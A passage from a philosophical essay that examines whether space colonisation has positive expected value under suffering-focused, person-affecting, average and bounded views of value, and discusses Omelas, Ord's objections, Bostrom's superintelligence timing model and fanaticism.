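Ursula K. Le Guin's 1973 story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" tests that belief with a single victim. Omelas is a very happy city, but its happiness depends on one child living in misery in a locked room. If anyone helped the child, the city would lose everything good about it. Most citizens accept this once they learn of it, but a few leave.

Tomasik argues that anyone who thinks Omelas should not exist should also reconsider space colonisation, because a spacefaring civilisation would almost certainly contain far more suffering relative to its happiness than Omelas, where one child suffers. One could object that the suffering in space is only a risk and our descendants might eliminate it. Tomasik replies that the citizens of Omelas don't want the child to suffer either, but they can't have their paradise without it. This reply is convincing to people who, like Tomasik,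 expect the risk to remain whatever anyone does, but less so to those who think careful planning could remove most of it.

Tomasik once took the other side. When he first read the Omelas story in 2006, he decided that caring so much about one child ignored the scale of everyone else's joy. Vinding points out that the real world is already much worse than Omelas, citing a survey in which around 200 million people put their lives in the lowest category.

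Mogensen doubts that the story supports a lexical view. Leaving the city does nothing for the child, so the people who walk away can't be trying to produce a better outcome. They probably refuse to take part in using an innocent person for their own benefit. Mogensen imagines a different case in which the child lives in a distant country and nobody benefits from her misery, but rescuing her would destroy the happiness of Omelas. In this case, he no longer feels that the happiness must be sacrificed. Another philosopher, Jamie Mayerfeld, says he still has the same intuition in this sort of case.

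If Mogensen is right, it matters why people suffer in each future. The digital workers in C resemble the child, because the economy runs on their labour. The suffering in B is mostly a side effect that benefits nobody. A person could therefore condemn C for how it uses people and still not believe that B's suffering outweighs all its happiness.

### Giving up happiness to avoid small pains

Ord tests the strictest views by imagining a utopia full of love, excitement and joy, with no suffering. Some event threatens to reduce everyone to a life whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. Nobody would suffer, so a strict negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent it. Tomasik thinks a lack of joy within a person's life is bad, but only because he regards it as a form of suffering. That doesn't answer Ord, who stipulates that nobody in the reduced world suffers. A minimalist has to say that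 these people have lost nothing that mattered in itself.

Ord then supposes that one person in the utopia pricks her thumb while smelling a rose, and that the pleasure of the smell more than makes up for it. On a lexical view without a threshold, it would be right to reduce everybody to a life of muzak and potatoes to prevent that pinprick. Few people can accept this, which is a good reason to adopt a threshold.

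A further objection applies more widely. People often accept some suffering for something they enjoy, as when they run for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Ord asks us to imagine that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, measured by how much each affects a person's own wellbeing. Strict negative utilitarians would have to prevent this, even though it would make everyone better off. A lexical view with a threshold implies the same whenever the suffering is bad enough.

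Minimalists can reply that people in such exchanges accept one problem to relieve another, since the exercise relieves worries about health and the play relieves boredom. This reply fits some cases better than others. But even if Ord is right about trade-offs within a life, we can infer little from them about the trade-off in colonisation, because the workers in C never receive any of D's happiness.

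Ord also claims that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* responds with a list from Knutsson that includes J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", and Wolf, who defended a related principle for population choices. The list shows that such views have academic supporters, though several of the people on it hold milder or modified versions. Knutsson (2016) also complains that Ord's essay makes strong claims without enough caveats.

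### Scope neglect and the sequence argument

Ord distrusts the intuition behind lexical views because it usually involves numbers nobody can picture. He quotes the philosopher David Pearce, who says no amount of happiness can justify the horrors of Auschwitz. Ord asks whether a year of life for the world's seven billion people could outweigh those horrors. He has no strong intuition either way, because the suffering of a million people feels much the same to him as that of a billion. Psychologists call this *scope neglect*, and it could also explain why the Very Repugnant Conclusion seems so bad, if readers imagine the victims vividly but fail to imagine trillions of barely happy people.

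But scope neglect makes us underestimate large amounts of suffering as well as large amounts of happiness. We feel little difference between 20 million tortured people and 20 billion. Some people also refuse the exchange when only one person is involved. In Tomasik's survey, almost half of the respondents would not accept a minute of burning for any number of happy years. Their refusal can't be explained by difficulty imagining large numbers of people. It still isn't decisive, because they may have failed to grasp how much happiness "any number" could include.

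To avoid relying on intuitions about large numbers, Ord offers an argument in small steps:

1. Line up levels of pain from extreme agony down to a pinprick, so that a person could barely tell each level from the next. If no level is infinitely worse than the next, a million people in agony are only finitely many times as bad as a million pinpricks.
2. Reduce the number of pinpricks one at a time. If no single pinprick makes an infinite difference, the agony is only finitely many times as bad as one pinprick.
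3. Some amount of happiness, such as a happy year, outweighs one pinprick.
4. If more happiness can always increase the value further, some amount of happiness outweighs the agony.

Anyone who keeps a lexical threshold has to deny one of these steps. They must accept that there is an infinite gap between two almost identical pains, that one more pinprick can make things infinitely worse, or that there is a level of value extra happiness can never reach. Ord finds all three implausible, though he thinks a person could accept one if they had to.

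Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the weight on extreme suffering is finite, not that it is small enough for happiness to outweigh such suffering in practice. If there are 1,000 levels, each twice as bad as the one below, the agony is about 10^301 times as bad as the pinprick. No civilisation could produce enough mild happiness to make up for that, since even Newberry's estimate for digital minds is only 10^54 lives. Someone persuaded by Ord could therefore keep nearly all her views about real futures.

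In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Vinding defends two kinds of threshold. One is abrupt, such as a line between mild discomfort and genuine pain. He argues that classical utilitarians accept an abrupt line too, because they think one barely noticeable pain is worse than any number of neutral experiences. But neutral experiences have no value to add up, so that result follows from ordinary arithmetic. The comparison doesn't explain why many real pains should fail to add up to a slightly worse one.

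The other kind of threshold has no sharp location. One way to construct it is to cap the total badness of any number of pains at a given level. Suppose one pain reaches half the cap for its level, and each level's cap is 1% lower than the one above. Enough pains at any level can outweigh one pain at the level just above. But 69 levels down, the cap is less than half the top level's cap, so no number of those pains can outweigh one pain at the top. This is consistent, and no two neighbouring levels are far apart. However, it implies that the agony of a billion people is less than twice as bad as the agony of one. Letting each pain use up less of its cap reduces the problem, but each extra victim's suffering still matters less when there are many others.

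### Gustafsson's counterexamples

In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) grants that many familiar objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts for classical utilitarianism, and looks for objections that don't. His main example compares two outcomes for the same people. In the first, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person is tortured for a century and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If a century of torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, a strict negative utilitarian has to choose the second outcome once there are more than a trillion people. Yet everyone would prefer the first, which is also more equal and contains no torture.

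Vinding notes that this doesn't affect lexical views on which torture is worse than any number of pinpricks. He adds that a classical utilitarian gets the right answer only because of the bliss. If the first outcome were a century of neutral experience followed by a pinprick, she would also have to choose the torture.

Gustafsson gives a second example against lexical views. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, and then one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone spends a century in pain just below that level. On a lexical view the second outcome is better, however many people there are. Vinding replies that this conclusion sounds less absurd if the threshold separates mild discomfort from genuine pain. But with a threshold that low, the view gives priority to a great deal of ordinary pain and comes close to strict negative utilitarianism.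 The reply doesn't help if the threshold is as high as torture, because everyone in the second outcome then spends a century in something barely short of torture.

Vinding also presents a counterexample to classical utilitarianism. In one outcome, everyone has a century of neutral experience. In the other, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else has 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure, and one tiny extra pleasure. With enough people, the tiny pleasures make the second outcome better by classical utilitarian standards. Responding to a similar case, Gustafsson suggests that people who don't find this conclusion intuitive may be imagining the pleasures as too weak. Vinding objects that this assumes what Gustafsson needs to show, that pleasure can cancel pain of the same intensity.

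### Whether an empty universe would be better

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that it implies it would be right to kill every sentient being painlessly, because this would prevent all future suffering on Earth. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection against his own moral theory in 1955, and R. N. Smart published the English version three years later. Ord adds that someone who thinks the average life contains more bad than good must also think that, other things being equal, it would be good if her mother died. He doubts that relatives' grief would change this conclusion, since by her own reckoning the death would prevent an enormous amount of harm.

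Knutsson does not deny that negative utilitarianism could require killing everyone, but he argues that classical utilitarianism has a similar problem, so a person who wants some form of utilitarianism can't use this objection to choose between them. If Earth had become a paradise without suffering, and someone could kill everybody and replace them with beings whose total happiness would be slightly greater, a classical utilitarian would have to approve. In the five-future example, killing everyone in B and using B's resources to create D would gain 999 units.

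Knutsson thinks the classical utilitarian's position is the worse of the two. We tend to accept killing most readily when it prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down a badly injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, but killing people to make room for happier ones has no comparable excuse.

Negative and classical utilitarians can both say that killing everyone would almost never be the best choice in practice. For negative utilitarians, one reason is that new life might evolve on Earth, or aliens might colonise space and cause more suffering than we would. Another is that AI is the technology most likely to cause human extinction, and it might then fill space with suffering minds. Classical utilitarians can say that a rushed attempt to replace humanity might fail and lose an enormous amount of happiness. Knutsson finds it roughly as likely that extermination will become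 optimal under negative utilitarianism as that replacement will under classical utilitarianism. Both groups can also recommend that people develop a firm disposition against mass killing, but Knutsson points out that this wouldn't change which act was right if the situation ever arose.

This comparison does not defend negative utilitarianism against people who reject both theories because they think killing innocent people is wrong even when it improves the outcome. It also leaves open whether an empty universe would be better than ours. Vinding, a former classical utilitarian, used to think the absence of sentient life was tragic. He reasoned that death is bad because it reduces the amount of life, so failing to create a happy person must be bad too. He now thinks death is bad because of the suffering and unfulfilled wishes it involves, which don't affect someone who never exists.

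Mogensen offers two replies on behalf of lexical views. One is to set the threshold at such an extreme depth of suffering that we can't be sure anybody will ever reach it. The other is to treat the view as a claim about which outcomes are better, reject any duty to bring about the best one, and add that we may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on adding up lives. The first reply is much less convincing for a civilisation spread through space. Even if only one life in a trillion trillion fell below the threshold, Newberry's 10^45 lives would include 10^21 of them. The second reply is better, and suffering-focused writers who think an empty universe would be preferable generally oppose trying to bring one about.

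In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises the theory itself, basing it on needs instead of pleasure and pain so that it does not imply a duty to end all sentient life.

### When a tiny risk overrides everything else

A strict negative utilitarian can handle small risks in the usual way, by multiplying the amount of suffering by its probability, so she could accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture to spare enough people a headache. Someone with a lexical view can't accept that trade if the torture is above the threshold and the headaches are below it.

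Suppose a policy raises D's probability from 1% to 50%, at A's expense, and also raises E's probability by one in a trillion. The policy adds 490 units of expected happiness and a billionth of a unit of expected suffering. If *w* is a million, its net value is still +489.999. On a lexical view, the policy would make things worse even if D were a billion times larger, because it increases expected extreme suffering.

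A lexical view resembles fanaticism, with extreme suffering in place of a vast prize, but it goes further. A fanatic needs a larger prize as the probability falls, whereas on a lexical view any chance of one tortured life, however small, outweighs any amount of happiness.

Mogensen mentions an objection by the philosopher Michael Huemer that lexical theories can't deal with risk without absurdity. Standard expected-value theory avoids the problem with an axiom called *continuity*. Given a good, a middling and a terrible outcome, a gamble between the good and the terrible is better than the middling outcome for certain, if the chance of the terrible one is small enough. Lexical views violate this axiom when the terrible outcome is above the threshold. A person can reject continuity without contradicting herself, but she must then explain what justifies ordinary activities such as driving to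 a picnic, which slightly raises the chance that somebody will burn to death in a crash.

A lexical view gives lesser goods, such as D's 1,000 units, some value in principle. In practice, they would hardly ever affect her decisions, because almost any choice slightly changes the expected amount of extreme suffering.

One remedy is to ignore changes in probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million. But small risks add up. If people make 100 million separate decisions, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing someone's torture, they ignore every one of those risks, although the chance that at least one decision causes torture is nearly 10%. A cut-off therefore has to apply to whole policies rather than single acts, and people would need a way to decide where one policy ends and another begins.

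A cut-off would permit the policy that adds 1 in a trillion to E's probability. It would not make the original five-future prospect acceptable on a lexical view, because in that prospect E has a 1 in 1,000 chance and C, which contains half a unit of extreme suffering, has a chance of nearly 1 in 5.

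## When new happy lives count for little, or value has a ceiling

A person can reject the argument without giving suffering extra weight. Nearly all the happiness in future D, the happiness-optimised future, belongs to people who don't exist yet, and the argument treats creating them as a gain. Some people deny that creating happy people is a gain. Others accept this but think each further happy life adds less value than the one before, or that value eventually stops growing.

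### The Asymmetry

On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. If a couple decides against having a child who would have been happy, nobody has missed out, because the child never exists. For the same reason, someone who holds this view need not regret a galaxy being left empty.

The same reasoning, applied consistently, would make the misery of new lives irrelevant too, since a child who is never born gains nothing by escaping a wretched life. Hardly anyone accepts this, so most people with person-affecting sympathies hold the *Asymmetry*, the view that creating a miserable life makes the outcome worse but creating a happy life does not make it better.

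Suppose that everyone in futures B to E of the five-future example is a new person. D's 1,000 units then count for nothing, while most of the suffering stays in the sum. The exact total depends on how happiness and suffering are spread across lives:

- If every life in B is good overall, and every digital worker in C has the same mixture of one part happiness to six parts suffering, B counts for 0, C for −5 and E for −1,000. The expected value is −1.945.
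- If some people in B and C do all the suffering and others have all the happiness, only the happy lives drop out. The expected value is −2.194, the same as for a strict negative utilitarian.

The Asymmetry is intuitive but hard to justify. One defence is that a miserable person could complain about having been created, whereas nobody exists to complain about a happy life that never began. But this makes outcomes hard to rank. Suppose a couple could have no child, have Ann with a welfare of 50, or have Ann with a welfare of 100. If creating a happy person leaves an outcome exactly as good as before, both outcomes with Ann are as good as childlessness, and so as good as each other, even though the second is better for Ann. A defender can reply that the outcomes with Ann are incomparable with childlessness, rather than equal to it. In that case D has no value relative to an empty universe,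 not even zero, so the sum can't be completed.

### What extinction would cost people alive today

Supporters of person-affecting views disagree about who counts. Some include only people alive now, while others include everyone who will exist whatever we do. Over long periods the two groups are nearly the same. Bostrom points out that any act with large effects on the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so who exists in later generations depends on what we choose.

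Much less is then at stake. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that if no living person survives long enough to benefit from space colonisation, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. He considered this a very important concern, comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, but not one that outweighs everything else.

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, put a price on preventing it. He made three main assumptions:

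- The world's 7.6 billion people have an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so if everyone died tomorrow they would lose 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total.
- The risk of extinction is 1% this century, or 1 in 10,000 each year.
- Spending $1 billion a year would cut that risk by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99% over the century.

On these figures alone, a year's spending saves 247,000 expected years of life at about $4,000 each. Lewis used ranges instead of single values for his inputs and estimated an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. That is more than the best global health charities spend to save a year of life, but less than rich countries pay to gain one through extra healthcare.

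The result depends heavily on the assumed risk. One of Lewis's readers assumed a 1 in 10 chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years and, as before, that $1 billion would cut the risk by a hundredth, from 10% to 9.9%. The spending would then save 8 million lives in expectation at $125 each, compared with at least $3,000 per life for a leading malaria charity.

Another reader objected that most supporters of person-affecting views accept the Asymmetry, and that anyone who also adds up welfare and gives it equal weight whenever it occurs will have the same priorities as a negative utilitarian. The totals of −1.945 and −2.194 support this. Lewis's estimate leaves out the future people whose misery the Asymmetry counts, so it applies only to people who ignore future lives or give little weight to distant ones.

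It also leaves out D. The figure of 247 billion years doesn't depend on the size of the universe, so nothing in Lewis's calculation can dominate expected value as D does on the total view.

### When people alive today might reach the vast future

Even if new happy lives count for little, a vast future can still dominate expected value because of what it could offer people already alive. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that some of them might survive to enjoy colonisation if researchers learn to halt ageing in time. He thought technological forecasts have such a poor record that nobody should be confident enough to put the chance below about 1%. If a survivor could expect a billion years of experience, a 1% chance of surviving gives a person 10 million expected years, compared with 40 years of ordinary life.

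This works only if extra resources keep improving a single person's life. Bostrom admitted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people with far less money. But Gates can't buy a longer lifespan or much greater mental powers, and the benefits of those might not level off.

In the example, people now alive would have to receive about a fifth of D's happiness to bring the total of −1.945 up to zero. If the 20 billion reachable galaxies were divided equally, each living person would own about two and a half, which would be enough galaxies to supply that share. But one mind might not be able to turn two galaxies into twice as much welfare as one. If an AI kills everyone to make hedonium, existing people get none of D's happiness and lose the rest of their lives. A person-affecting view then ranks D below a future in which humanity stays on Earth.

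Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should care more about speed than a total utilitarian, because she must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that many people now alive will die of old age while they wait.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked this trade-off out for AI that far exceeds human abilities. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. With such an AI's help, everyone might have a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying each year, about 0.07%, which would give them roughly 1,400 years. If launching the AI has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

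(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If the AI only extended the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the AI safer. In his simplest model of delay, which doesn't discount future years, a risk that falls by 10% a year gives these answers:

- At a starting risk of 5%, launch at once.
- At 20%, wait about eight months.
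- At 50%, wait about nine years.

A total utilitarian would wait far longer. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that reducing risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. At that rate, and if we ignore other dangers in the meantime, someone facing a 50% risk would wait about 170 years, until almost none of the risk was left.

Many people value an extra year less if they already expect a thousand. Bostrom models this with a curve from health economics, on which 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. The highest acceptable risk then falls only from 97% to about 93%. On the same curve, a 1% chance of a billion years is still worth about 3,000 times as much as 40 years for certain.

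Bostrom notes that *x*, which the inequality limits to 97%, could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The inequality would then justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years each, an average of 42 years per person across the original population. Adding up years across people permits this even when no new people count, so many who hold person-affecting views will want some further protection for those who lose.

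Bostrom does not recommend a policy on this basis. He leaves out future generations and digital minds, and lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. The calculation also doesn't depend on a vast future, because 1,400 years of good health are enough to justify large risks even if nobody ever leaves the Solar System.

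### Averages, critical levels and variable value

Other views let new people count but do not simply add up their welfare. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define three of the best known:

- On *average utilitarianism*, a population's value is its average welfare.
- On a *critical-level view*, each life adds its welfare minus a fixed amount, *c*. A life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above *c*.
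- On a *variable-value view*, a population's value is its average welfare multiplied by a factor that rises with the number of people but levels off.

Total and average utilitarianism can disagree about whether to help existing people or create new ones. In one example, 10 billion people each have a welfare of 1. One option raises everyone to 2, and the other leaves them at 1 but creates new people with a welfare of 1.5. On the total view, the second option is better if it creates more than about 6.7 billion people. On the average view, the first is better however many people the second creates, because adding lives at 1.5 can't raise the average to 2.

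The amounts in the five-future example are totals, so applying average utilitarianism to it takes some further invented numbers. Suppose the average life scores 50 in B, −50 in C, 100 in D and −100 in E, and the average in A is 0. The expected average is then:

0.30 × 50 − 0.189 × 50 + 0.01 × 100 − 0.001 × 100 = +6.45

B contributes 15 of the 16 positive units and D only 1, so the likely futures determine the result whether D fills one galaxy or a billion. But the intensity of the happiness still matters to an average utilitarian. If hedonium took the form of a few enormous minds with an average welfare of 10,000, D would contribute 100 units and dominate again.

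On a variable-value view, population size matters at first. Suppose the factor is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1 trillion), where *n* is the number of people. It is about 1% for 10 billion people, 50% for a trillion, and practically 100% for any population that fills a galaxy. At that size the view works like average utilitarianism, so making D even larger adds almost nothing.

On a critical-level view, the value of a large future has no limit, but it can be negative. If each life in D has ten times the critical level of welfare, subtracting that level for each life removes a tenth of the happiness, and D is worth +900. If each life has only 80% of the critical level, the amount subtracted is larger than the total happiness, and D is worth −250. So the result depends on how hedonium divides into lives. A million years of bliss could belong to one mind or to a trillion brief ones, and Moorhouse and MacAskill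 point out that a future full of happy but short-lived beings might be bad on such a view. Someone who thinks only the experience matters will find it odd that dividing the same experience among more minds could make an excellent future terrible.

Critical-level views have another problem. If *c* is above zero, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living is worse than a population in misery. If *c* is zero, the view becomes the total view, which implies the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living is better.

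### How other people's lives bring the argument back

Tarsney and Thomas show that the size of the future matters even under average utilitarianism if the universe contains a large *background population*, meaning lives that are the same whatever we choose. These include every animal that has ever died and any aliens we can't reach.

Suppose the background has *N* lives with an average welfare of *c*, and we can add *n* lives with an average of *w*. The average for everyone changes by:

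*n* × (*w* − *c*) ÷ (*N* + *n*)

If *N* is much larger than *n*, the denominator is almost the same whatever we do. Options then rank by *n* × (*w* − *c*), as they would on a critical-level view with the background's average as the critical level, so twice as many happy people are worth twice as much.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable-value views behave the same way when the background population is large enough. Many views that treat inequality as bad also come to resemble additive ones as the background population grows, provided its distribution of welfare stays fixed. An exception is a view that gives people less weight the better off they are relative to everyone else, with the weights shrinking towards zero. On this view, when the background population is large, a tiny benefit to someone worse off can outweigh an astronomical benefit to someone only slightly better off.

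The result therefore requires a background that is large compared with the population at stake. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming 100 billion alive at a time and one in ten dying each year. Including all vertebrates over 500 million years raises the estimate to 5 × 10^20. Weighting animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a human, still gives about 10^13 for mammals alone.

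To see how this affects the value of survival, they imagine 10 billion people alive now, each with a welfare of 1, a 50% chance of catastrophe, and 10^17 people, each with a welfare of 2, if humanity survives on Earth. They set the background's average welfare at 0. The table converts their results into the reduction in catastrophe risk that would justify lowering everyone's present welfare by 1%.

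| View | Background lives | Fall in risk that justifies the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | None | 1 in 200 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^13 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^20 | 1 in 2 billion |
| Critical-level view | Any number | 1 in 2 billion |

With 10^20 background lives, average utilitarians and supporters of the critical-level view agree almost exactly. But a civilisation in space could contain far more people than there have ever been animals. If 10^52 people might live in the future, the same formulas give about 1 in 4 trillion for average utilitarians, still with 10^20 background lives, and about 1 in 10^44 on the critical-level view. So past animals make humanity's survival extremely important to an average utilitarian, but its value stops growing once future people greatly outnumber those animals. It would keep growing only if there were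 many other civilisations. The universe is at least 150 times larger than the part we could reach, so if civilisations are common, more than 99% of them should be out of reach. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about this than about the animals.

The background population also determines which lives count as improvements. If it consists mainly of small wild animals that die young, its average welfare is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative, so most happy lives in D would raise it. If it consists of blissful alien civilisations, the good but imperfect lives in B would lower the average, and an average utilitarian would have to regret those lives because of aliens whom nobody will ever meet.

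To avoid such results, an average utilitarian could ignore the past and distant aliens, and count only lives that our choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that this can bring people with identical values into conflict. In their example, Alice can create one person with a welfare of 0, who will die before Bob chooses, or one with a welfare of −1, who will still be alive. Bob can then create three people at 5 or one person at 6. If the earlier person has died, Bob ignores him and creates the one person at 6. If the person at −1 is alive, Bob creates three at 5, because adding more happy people raises the average further. Alice foresees this and creates the unhappy person, because the overall average will then be 3.5 instead of 3. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three at 5.

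### A ceiling on value

Someone may prefer to limit the value of a future directly. Suppose no future can be worth more than +10 or less than −10. B and C are unaffected, but D falls to +10 and E, the suffering-optimised future, rises to −10. The expected value becomes:

0.30 × 1 − 0.189 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = −0.555

So a classical utilitarian who adopts this ceiling changes her mind about the whole prospect without revising any probability or giving suffering extra weight. D supplies a quarter of the positive value instead of nearly all of it. The table compares some alternatives.

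| How value grows | D | E | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | +1,000 | −1,000 | +8.355 |
| Limits at +10 and −10 | +10 | −10 | −0.555 |
| Limit at +10 only | +10 | −1,000 | −1.545 |
| Limit at −10 only | +1,000 | −10 | +9.345 |
| Square root of the net amount | +31.6 | −31.6 | +0.16 |

The square-root rule also shrinks C from −5 to about −2.2, which is why the total is just above zero. A large enough D would still dominate under this rule, because the total keeps growing unless value has a ceiling. If D held a million units, its square root would be 1,000, and D would again contribute 10 units and dominate.

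Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that what the ceiling applies to matters more than people expect. The natural option is a ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole. If the universe is huge and contains many other civilisations, humanity can change that total by only a tiny fraction. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over so short a stretch, so D would still be worth about 1,000 times as much as B. The ceiling would then make no difference to our choices, for much the same reason that a large background population makes average utilitarians choose as total utilitarians would.

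The ceiling affects the argument only if it applies to the difference that humanity makes. Such a ceiling is harder to justify, because it implies that a happy galaxy would matter less if our descendants had already filled other galaxies with happy lives than if aliens had.

The limit can apply to the net total or to good and bad separately. Suppose D contains 1,000 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. If the net total is limited to 10, D is worth 10. If happiness and suffering are each limited to 10, they cancel out and D is worth nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate limits more natural, and conclude that on such views a great future must contain almost nothing bad. Limiting the net total avoids this, but a future with a million units of happiness and 999,000 of suffering would then be as good as one of pure bliss.

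A limit on how bad things can be is much harder to accept than a limit on how good they can be. If E can't be worse than −10, then once it contains 10 units of suffering, a torturer who doubles the number of victims doesn't make E worse. But many people feel that a trillion copies of the same happy life are little better than a billion, so a view that limits only the good has some appeal.

But that combination has a serious defect. In a civilisation where everyone is glad to be alive, suffering might amount to only a millionth of happiness. With a ceiling of 10 on the good, that civilisation becomes bad overall once it contains more than 10 million units of happiness, because its suffering then exceeds 10 units. This happens even if it grows only by adding people whose lives are as good as those before. Someone who thinks that no life's happiness makes up for its own suffering could accept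 this. But anyone who thinks a person's joys can outweigh his headaches has to explain why the joys stop doing so when enough other people are happy.

The asymmetric ceiling is easier to defend for goods that people share than for welfare itself. Once a civilisation has proved a theorem, a second proof elsewhere adds little, whereas each person in pain has a pain of her own. That supports a limit on the value of discovery, but not on the value of the discoverers' happiness. (Philosophers also use limits on value as a reply to fanaticism, which raises separate problems about risk.)

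### What a universe of hedonium would lack

The case for D is weaker on an *objective list theory*, which counts goods such as knowledge and friendship as parts of welfare alongside pleasure, because hedonium may have neither. If welfare is instead getting what one wants, the result depends on whether hedonium has desires. If it does, designers could presumably give it one easily satisfied desire and satisfy it endlessly, but few people would consider that very valuable.

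The obvious response is to fill D with rich human-like lives, though these would yield less happiness from the same resources. As calculated earlier, the expected value is −0.645 if D holds 100 units instead of 1,000 and nothing else changes. It turns positive if D holds more than about 165 units, so rich lives would have to be at least about a sixth as efficient as hedonium. A future of rich lives might also be more likely, because more people would want to create it. If a D of 100 units had a 5% chance, with the extra probability taken from A, the expected value would be +3.355. Someone who values friendship and achievement can therefore find that a small chance of a vast future dominates expected value, provided that more of those goods keeps adding value.

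Diversity may not add up in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future of identical lives, each perfected for welfare, could lose almost all its value if variety matters. A civilisation need not run out of different lives, since 150 independent yes-or-no differences allow 2^150 combinations. That is more than 10^45, the number of biological lives in Newberry's estimate for the affectable universe. It is less clear whether one more variation on a happy life is worth anything for being different. If it isn't, the value of variety has a ceiling in practice, and beyond it extra lives add value only through each person's welfare.

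Some objections concern how people treat each other rather than what their lives contain. Suppose the digital workers in C enjoyed their work, so that C held 6 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. A hedonist would now count C as a good future. But Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that owning a being with moral status may be wrong in itself, even if it is happy and wants to work. Death might also be bad in itself, in which case a civilisation that runs countless minds briefly and then switches them off would do enormous harm. Richer lives don't answer either objection, because owners could give digital minds friendship and knowledge and still own them.

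If each rights violation is a bad that adds to the others, a larger future contains more of them, and size counts against D as strongly as it counted in D's favour. If rights instead limit what anyone may do, they don't lower D's value as an outcome. A person could then agree that a universe of hedonium would be by far the best outcome and still refuse to dismantle even one inhabited planet to build it.

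## Whether a small probability should be allowed to settle the matter

Each total so far multiplies every future's value by its probability and adds up the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, orthodox decision theory recommends this kind of calculation, but ethical questions raise problems for it. A person could accept every number in the five-future example and still object to the rule, because the happiness-optimised future D has only a 1% chance of happening, yet including it changes the total from −1.645 to +8.355.

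### Pascal's mugging and the deathbed trades

Philosophers often test the rule with a story called *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow and use magic to give you an enormous number of happy years. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if you give his promise any fixed probability above zero, he can name a number of years so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. Doubting bigger promises more avoids this result only if their probability falls at least as fast as the promised number of years grows, and it is hard to show that it always does.

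Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that refusing gambles at very long odds is harder than it looks. In their story, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of ten years. You accept, and he keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

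| Trades made | Happy years on offer | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 6,905 | 10^6,905 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent, and multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But if you accept all 50,000, you will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that anyone who compares gambles like these has to take one of three positions:

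- **Accept fanaticism**, which they call recklessness, and agree that the last ticket is better than the first.
- **Be timid**, and turn down at least one trade. A timid person will sometimes refuse any increase in a prize, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in the chance of winning it.
- **Give up transitivity**, the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Each ticket could then be better than the one before, although the last is not better than the first.

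Giving up transitivity can make a person lose money. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, and the first to the last, would pay a little for every trade and then pay again to get the first ticket back. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this position aside and compare the other two.

A person who turns down one of the devil's trades needs a rule for where to stop, and the rules philosophers have proposed affect D very differently.

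### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that we should accept fanaticism because every alternative is worse. He imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research into running minds on an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research might have a 1 in 10^100 chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Wilkinson's intuition is that she should save the person from malaria, but he does not trust it. He cites experiments in which many people treated a 1% chance of permanent harm from an operation as no risk, and would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

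These experiments are a good reason not to dismiss D just because a 1% chance feels like nothing. They are weaker evidence about a chance of 1 in 10^100. Psychologists can show that ignoring a 1% risk is a mistake because such risks come true often enough to count, but nobody can check intuitions about such a tiny chance in a similar way.

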